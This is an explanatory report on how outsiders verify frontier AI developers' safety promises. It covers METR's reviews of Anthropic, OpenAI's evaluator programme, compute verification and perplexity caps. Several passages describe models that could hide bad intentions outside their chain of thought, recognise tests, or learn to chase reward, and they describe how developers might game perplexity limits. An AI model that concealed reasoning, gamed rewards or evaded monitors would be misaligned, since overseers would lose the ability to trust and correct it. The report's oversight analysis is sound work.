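Mowshowitz quotes a rule about staff conversations from Apollo's announcement. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose that one such fact in ten is damaging, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of the damaging facts and 20% of the harmless ones, since harmless facts can be confidential too. For a reader, learning of a refusal then raises the chance that the fact is damaging from 10% to about 31%. If Apollo could not report the refusal, the reader would have no reason to suspect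 anything.

The right also gives a company some reason to refuse less often. It works less well when a company refuses nearly everything, because a refusal then carries almost no information. An evaluator also can't describe some facts as missing without revealing them. METR had this problem at Anthropic in the autumn.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that the scopes are narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None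 of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its promise under the White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor by 31 December, and doesn't mention the 12 September pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who found the conditions unacceptable.

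OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns to help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have heard informally.

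METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer that has promised to protect its weights has good reason to be cautious. Security explains the on-site devices and screened staff better than it explains the restriction on conversations, because a person whom OpenAI trusts with source code and training data could presumably be trusted to talk informally with an engineer.

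Evaluators are much more likely to detect a breach if they can interview more employees. Suppose each employee has an independent one in five chance of knowing about a breach and mentioning it. An evaluator would learn of the breach 20% of the time from one interview and 89% of the time from ten. Ten people from a list the company wrote are a worse sample, even if the list was written in good faith, because the company will tend to name the staff who work on the official account of the subject.

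The critics are right if the pledge is read literally. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, even though it had good reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment early in 2027, though the details aren't settled. For now, the pledge looks unfulfilled rather than abandoned. If the second phase has the same terms, it will be harder to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

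### What METR concluded in 2025

METR has the longest public record of checking a company's claims about its own risk. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, after a process that took about ten weeks:

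1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with an internal critique by its own staff.
2. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.
3. METR asked for more evidence on five subjects, from the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors to whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.
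4. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers over Slack, but METR had managed only one interview when it published. It found no substantial inconsistency.
5. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information and changed nothing.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its intentions on complex tasks, partly because it would have to plan the deception in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR replied that a model might act on bad goals "instinctually", as people do many things without thinking them through in words, and that training could teach it this habit. A model might also learn to recognise tests without mentioning them.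 METR still thought the risk was low, because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much with such habits.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions and found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. In most respects this was a good model for a review. But METR couldn't directly verify some of what Anthropic told it, such as estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models, and one interview does little to test whether a company is being honest.

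### What METR concluded in 2026

A year later METR was much less comfortable. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it had much faith in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

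METR was in effect telling readers that its detection rate might be low, in which case a clean report should reassure them only slightly. That reassurance is also short-lived. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm won't apply to a successor that can, whereas an argument based on good safeguards might.

The redactions also mattered more this time. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know that the public report gave too optimistic a picture only because of METR's review.

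Two more METR documents followed on 5 November, both about AI speeding up AI research. The worry is that if a company's models do much of the work of building their successors, development could move too fast for anyone to oversee. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider's doubt is useful here because the Seoul commitments leave such judgements to the companies.

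*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version that METR saw. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No tracker could have made that correction, because the public sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate.

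METR's own assessment covered the period up to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. From 12 August to 29 October, the team had scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and conversations with researchers. Much of the work therefore came before the employee-like access began. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

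METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

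METR got more access between 2025 and 2026, but readers got a smaller share of the evidence. This may be hard to avoid, because an evaluator with more access sees more that is worth hiding. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same ground. Yet a promise about pacing has to convince those same developers. If the evidence that developer B is keeping a reasonable pace would also teach developer A how to go faster, A can't inspect it and has to decide how far to trust METR.

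In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that trust in evaluators' private judgements is enough yet. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that auditors need something to audit against, but companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. If the judgements stay private, the field can't develop those standards either. An accountant's one-sentence opinion is useful because other accountants would mostly reach the same opinion from the same books, whereas METR's own team didn't entirely agree on how fast Anthropic was going.

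### How independent are they?

Gyges makes the harshest case against METR, arguing that it has too few people, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority at Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

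The comparison with banks is weak here, as Gyges also argues. A bank supervisor works for the state and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas six METR employees work inside Anthropic at its invitation. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, which might make the comparison more accurate.

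Experiments in other industries show how much an auditor's pay can affect what the auditor reports. This looks like less of a problem for METR than for an ordinary auditor. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its own funding update, and Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Transluce is unpaid. Goodfire's position is more commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, which at least suggests that it values remaining a separate company.

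Access matters more than money here. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can't do its work if developers stop letting it in, and both Transluce's hoped-for second assessment and METR's place at Anthropic depend on the company's goodwill. Even without a threat, that dependence may lead an evaluator to choose the gentler of two fair ways to phrase a criticism.

OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Whether or not the accusation was fair, their former colleagues have reason to think that talking informally with an evaluator could get them fired. A clear list of permitted conversations restricts employees, but it could also give them some protection. It would protect them better if it barred the company from punishing anyone for what they tell an evaluator in those conversations.

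METR's published statements are evidence against all this. Five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR called the company's risk report far from adequate, and two weeks later it questioned whether Anthropic had recognised its own warning threshold. METR could have phrased both criticisms more gently. Its purpose is also to study catastrophic risks, so it is probably inclined to worry, which makes its reassurances more credible than those of an AI enthusiast.

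METR agreed with Anthropic's central conclusion that risk was low in all three of its reviews, in October 2025, October 2026 and November 2026. The risk may really have been low, but nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if METR concluded that a model about to earn Anthropic billions of dollars was dangerous.

### Whether the evaluators changed anything

The clearest effect comes from the 2025 review. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems,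 and the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover something about its own model, which is more than a tracker can usually do.

The change was to a document, however. Opus 4 and 4.1 were both on the market before the review began, so it couldn't have affected whether Anthropic released them. The reviews of October and November 2026 were also retrospective, and METR's judgement on the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. There is no public sign that any of these reports led a company to delay a release or stop a training run, though METR never concluded that the risk was high enough to require either.

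OpenAI's internal monitoring is a better candidate for a practice that changed because of METR's work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports gaps that METR found in the monitoring. OpenAI has since extended it to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models, though it might have done so anyway after the incidents of that summer.

The pilots that began in November and December could have effects that outsiders never hear about. OpenAI gets time to fix problems before the evaluators publish, and Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who may correct a fault in a training run months before anyone outside learns of it.

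## Which AI safety promises an outsider can check

How much a witness can establish depends on both the promise and the witness's access. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could confirm in an hour that a test report exists, but might spend a year there without becoming sure that no other team was training a model elsewhere.

Whether an outsider can check a promise depends largely on whether the check is for correctness or completeness, a distinction nuclear inspectors also use. A company's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose developer B gives a verifier a list of 200 training jobs, and ten of the entries are false. A verifier who examines 20 entries at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the entries were all true but B had left ten other jobs off the list, the verifier could examine all 200 and find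 nothing wrong.

To find an omission, the verifier needs a second source that B didn't prepare for it, such as electricity bills, chip invoices or informal conversations with engineers. If B promises to do something once, like running a test, the verifier mostly needs to check that B's evidence is correct. If B promises to do something every time, or never to do it, the verifier also needs to check that the evidence is complete. Most promises that would reassure a rival are of this second kind.

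### Six promises and the evidence for them

| Promise | Public information | Records and interviews | Model access | Hardware measurements | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Settles it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Whether anyone follows the framework |
| Test a model before release | A report and its date | When the test ran and on which version | Whether the results hold up | Little | Bad results that left no record |
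| Secure the model weights | Policies and certificates | Who can copy the weights, and what staff do in practice | Nothing | Whether chips keep the weights encrypted | A theft that nobody noticed |
| Monitor every internal use | Almost nothing | Which systems the monitor covers, and known exceptions | Whether the monitor catches planted misbehaviour | Whether chips are running unlisted jobs | Uses too small to show up |
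| Stay under a limit on computing or capability | Rough estimates | Training logs and internal scores | What the model can do when tested | Total computation at known sites | Abilities that the tests failed to draw out |
| Run no secret project | Satellite images, building permits | Budgets, chip purchases, rumours | Nothing | Unexplained activity at known sites | Sites that nobody knows about |

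A tracker alone can establish whether a developer kept the first promise, provided the text defines its terms. Google and its parliamentary critics could disagree about Gemini 2.5 Pro because nobody had written down whether a public preview counts as a release.

A verifier needs model access to check one part of the second promise and records to check another. If B reports that its model solved 12% of a set of laboratory problems and a verifier gets 35% from the same model, B probably tested an earlier version or didn't try very hard to get good results. But a test that the verifier runs in March can't show whether B ran its own before releasing the model in January. To establish that, the verifier needs dated logs or accounts from people who remember the week in question.

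A verifier can check a developer's precautions against theft of its model weights, but no one can verify that the weights have never been stolen. Ordinary employees are unusually good witnesses to whether the precautions are followed. If the policy allows only 40 people to copy the weights and an engineer outside that group mentions doing so last week, the verifier learns that the policy was broken, which they could not have learned from the policy document.

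The fourth promise is hard to check because of the word "every". A monitor may work perfectly on the systems it covers while an agent runs unwatched on a system that nobody connected to the monitor. The verifier therefore has to compare the list of monitored systems with a separate list of everything the company is running, and a fast-growing company may not have that second list.

Secret projects are the hardest to check, because a verifier can't test a model that nobody has shown them. The chance that an employee reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. With five employees, it is 10%. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a secret project may need fewer people, which would make employee reports a less reliable way to detect it.

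On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei made a promise that is hard for an outsider to check: Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Release dates can't confirm the delay, since Anthropic already had at least two unreleased models that were stronger than any it had released. METR's staff inside the company could look at what its chips were doing in December, but they would also need to know how to distinguish pretraining the next model from running a large experiment.

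### How a compliance review works

In a compliance review, an independent party can use company records and interviews to assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough. A developer can therefore weaken its framework and still pass a compliance review.

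No single kind of firm is well suited to the job. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of checking companies against rules and handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but have less of that experience, and had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The obvious remedy is to hire one of each, though this makes contracts more complicated and responsibility somewhat less clear. Anthropic roughly did this by choosing METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

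The reviewer then needs a standard. Safety frameworks contain commitments such as soliciting feedback on a report, which almost any conduct could satisfy. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with this:

1. The reviewer grades each commitment as written. This is cheap, and readers can compare the grades with the framework, but much depends on the reviewer's interpretation.
2. The company or a hired firm turns each commitment into an objective and a list of controls, which are specific measures that either exist or don't. The reviewer tests a random selection.
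3. The reviewer rates how mature each process is, from improvised at level one to the best in its field at level five, and compares the rating with a target, often level three.

One example of the second method starts from the objective that a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) should stay accurate after release. The controls include two named staff members who watch for problems, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these. But a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case, so a perfect score shows that the company followed the controls and only suggests that it met the objective.

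The evidence comes in four tiers, each more revealing and more sensitive than the last. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is supposed to do what. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether a process exists. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and sitting in on meetings, can show whether people follow the process when they are busy. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

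Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the most modest, an accounting firm reads structural documents and grades the framework as written. The company announces that a review took place but delays nothing, whatever the result. In the most thorough, accountants and specialists use all four tiers every year, publish a summary and give important stakeholders a detailed report. The company holds back certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

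A company could probably present the modest package as the outside audit that the White House Accord requires, although organisation charts can't show whether a control is working. The Accord's deadlines also let a company choose something close to that package. Even the thorough package is slow for this industry. Anthropic released at least four leading models between June and November 2026, so an annual review would examine many decisions after they had stopped mattering. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by a particular event, and a planned release seems the right event for any promise about testing.

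Giving outside reviewers more access creates risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who stores notes on a developer's defences creates a new target for thieves. Employees may also censor themselves because they fear their managers or because a written admission could later help prove negligence. The paper recommends tracking which files reviewers open and interviewing staff in private. Both measures are sensible, but a company that tracks its reviewers too closely will also learn whom they have been talking to.

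### Checking how much computing a developer used

A compliance review relies heavily on what people write and say. Hardware measurements could provide the independent second source needed to establish completeness, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an early version of this idea. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and inspectors would later match the snapshots with the developer's records.

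Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a much fuller account. They write mainly about agreements between states, but a company could be the party under inspection. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer tells the verifier what chips it has and where they are.
2. It declares every large job that the chips ran, including the code, the data and the model that resulted, ideally in a form that keeps the contents confidential.
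3. The verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, starting from one saved snapshot and checking that the result matches the next.
4. The verifier tests the resulting model for whatever the rule concerns, such as dangerous abilities.
5. The verifier estimates how much work the chips did in total and checks that the declared jobs account for it.
6. The verifier looks for data centres that the developer never mentioned.

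The third and fourth steps check correctness, and the last two check completeness. A developer that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If the verifier would catch a false job record 90% of the time, an unexplained workload 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 10% of the time, a determined cheat will hide a data centre and have a 10% chance of being caught.

The total in the fifth step is simple arithmetic. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is well below the 10^26 threshold for frontier AI in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer that promised to stay below 10^26 could train on these chips for about 290 days.

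Measurement error can be a serious problem, however. If a site has 100,000 such chips and the verifier's power meters are accurate to within 10%, the developer could hide the work of 10,000 chips, or another 3 × 10^25 operations every 90 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's December disclosures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A run hidden within the meters' error might therefore produce a leading model, though a run of that size used to look small.

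Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they ran | Existing chips may be insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
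| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted computers rerun samples | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts expose a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

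As of 2025, the last three needed relatively little preparation. Parts of the first already existed, since many chips have features that stop them from running unauthorised software. But Baker and colleagues expected that a determined cheat could get around all three hardware layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Someone still had to develop tamper-proof enclosures, build the trusted computers, and find ways to detect code and data designed to survive a partial rerun. The paper suggests that developers voluntarily host pilot projects, which seems better than waiting for a treaty.

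A nonprofit verifier would have fewer layers of verification than a government because it has no spies. But a company can invite it to install meters right away, while rival states might take years to agree on who builds them.

Verifying precisely how much computing a developer uses is less useful if that amount no longer tracks capability. Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that laws relied on the link between larger pretraining runs and more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. By December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. A limit on capability itself is attractive because better algorithms wouldn't automatically make it obsolete.

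### The cap that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

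They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most progress in AI comes from training models to predict text better, and that perplexity measures that improvement directly.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. The product of these probabilities is 1/16. Its fourth root, 1/2, is a kind of average probability, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 2. This is the same perplexity the model would have if each token had been a choice between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the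 natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 0.69 in this example.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, this means a perplexity of about 2, as in the example. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the faster rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, so a limit in that range would have to be in place very soon to matter.

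The trend may be less exact than it looks. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

### What a verifier would have to measure

To tell developer A that B is under a limit of, say, 0.70, a verifier would first need a test text that neither developer controls. OpenAI's own code wouldn't work, because OpenAI can't give it to competitors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily. The third party should also keep the dataset secret, because a company under a cap would rather do badly on the test and might leave out training material that resembles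 it, instead of training on the test as it might for an ordinary benchmark.

The verifier would also need a common unit for measuring loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.585, so a minimum of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would mostly fix this.

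Next, the verifier would have to test the right model. Perplexity applies to the base model, which exists before the later stages of training and is usually not released to the public. The developer would have to hand over that model and prove that its current models came from it, much as in the third step of the procedure for checking computing.

Deliberate underperformance is another problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A developer could easily do this more subtly by taking a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 on a 1,000-token test text and training it to give just one of those tokens a probability of 10^-30. That token raises the average by about 0.07, to 0.77, so the model scores slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra but has lost almost no useful ability.

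A competent verifier who looked at the loss on each token would catch this trick. To catch better tricks, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to briefly train the model themselves to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that gaming may be hard to define. A developer might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and the model's perplexity would then no longer measure quite the same thing.

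All of this concerns correctness. To know that B had no better model elsewhere, the verifier would still have to account for B's chips.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

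First, perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

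A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game perplexity. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a developer could raise it and lose almost nothing, for example by changing how training winds down or by adding a second objective. To look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could discover that lie more easily than they could detect manipulated perplexity. This argument works well for models on sale but less well for unreleased ones, because a developer could give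 the verifier a weakened copy and keep the strong one for its own staff.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers more dangerous. The company runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to pursue high scores. In its automated audits of four recent Claude models, misbehavior scores fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

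The evidence comes from only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

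The two companies disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and himself named progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models. Amodei has also suggested a pause of some days before a newly trained model starts helping with capability research.

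In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates what a cap on perplexity alone would achieve. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the leading edge, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the largest developers, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Someone who thinks safety research is behind would value that slowdown greatly, but it falls far short of keeping capability under a limit.

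Larsen and colleagues support the cap for similar reasons, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Their main regret is that developers would keep discovering better training methods they couldn't use. A company that later broke the agreement could use those methods to catch up very quickly, so breaking it would become more tempting the longer the cap lasted. A verifier would need to detect a breach within weeks.

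Kaplan's first objection seems to rule out perplexity as the only limit. The second would matter less if embedded evaluators could read the training code. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but it would give the verifier more to check and the developers more to dispute. Neither company has yet proposed who should settle those disputes.

### Why rivals might use an intermediary

OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their loss curves by publishing them. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and Kaplan's chart included three models that Anthropic hadn't released. Rivals can therefore exchange a handful of scores without an intermediary. But the scores prove little without the code, data and base models behind them, which no developer will publish.

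Trade secret law gives companies another reason to be cautious. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that openly shows its training methods to a competitor may lose that protection, while one that shows them to an intermediary under a confidentiality agreement generally keeps it. The intermediary could run the test text on each developer's premises, read the code there and tell the other developers only whether the model was under the limit. Even these answers reveal a little, because if B's answer changes from "under" to "at the limit" in March, A learns how fast B is moving.

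Antitrust law pushes in the same direction, because competitors who exchange sensitive information can use it to collude, or look as if they have. In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued health care guidelines describing a kind of price and cost data exchange that they would not normally challenge. To qualify, a third party had to collect the data, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it, and in a way that kept anyone from identifying an individual provider's figures.

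The agencies withdrew those guidelines in 2023, and a safety score isn't a price. Still, judged by their conditions, a capability cap fits the traditional form of safe exchange badly. Only five of the Accord's signatories train frontier models. An average would be useless to A, which needs to know about B in particular. At the recent pace, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by 0.039 in three months, more than the gap between its unreleased model and 0.70.

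An intermediary also can't solve the larger antitrust problem, which is the agreement itself. If competitors agree to hold back their products, doing so through a consultant makes little difference. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which developers could use the measure "individually", each adopting the limit and committing not to cross it. This sounds like another set of parallel promises, perhaps chosen to avoid the antitrust problem. Companies that want to make their promises conditional on their rivals' conduct would probably need approval from Congress or the antitrust agencies first.

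All sides would need to trust the intermediary to an unusual degree. Someone who had read the training code of five developers would know more about the frontier than any of them. A developer might be happy to show its methods to a small team of evaluators, but much less willing if the same people had spent the previous month at a competitor. METR, which has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, will face this problem whether or not anyone adopts a cap.

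## Experiments and industry studies on outside auditors

Whether a developer should believe an auditor depends partly on how auditors behave when the client pays them and when someone checks their work. Economists have randomly assigned auditors to factories and village roads, though nobody has yet done so with AI companies. These experiments can show what the auditor changed because they include a comparison group of similar organisations that faced a different audit or none, which the scores given to AI companies lacked.

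### Polluting plants in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to have yearly outside audits. For each audit, an auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The scheme's rules included safeguards that seemed sensible. No audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, every team had to renew its certificate every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

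Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the board's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. A lottery put half of them into a new system:

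1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

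The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, which showed how honestly those auditors had been reporting.

The ordinary auditors were not very honest. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

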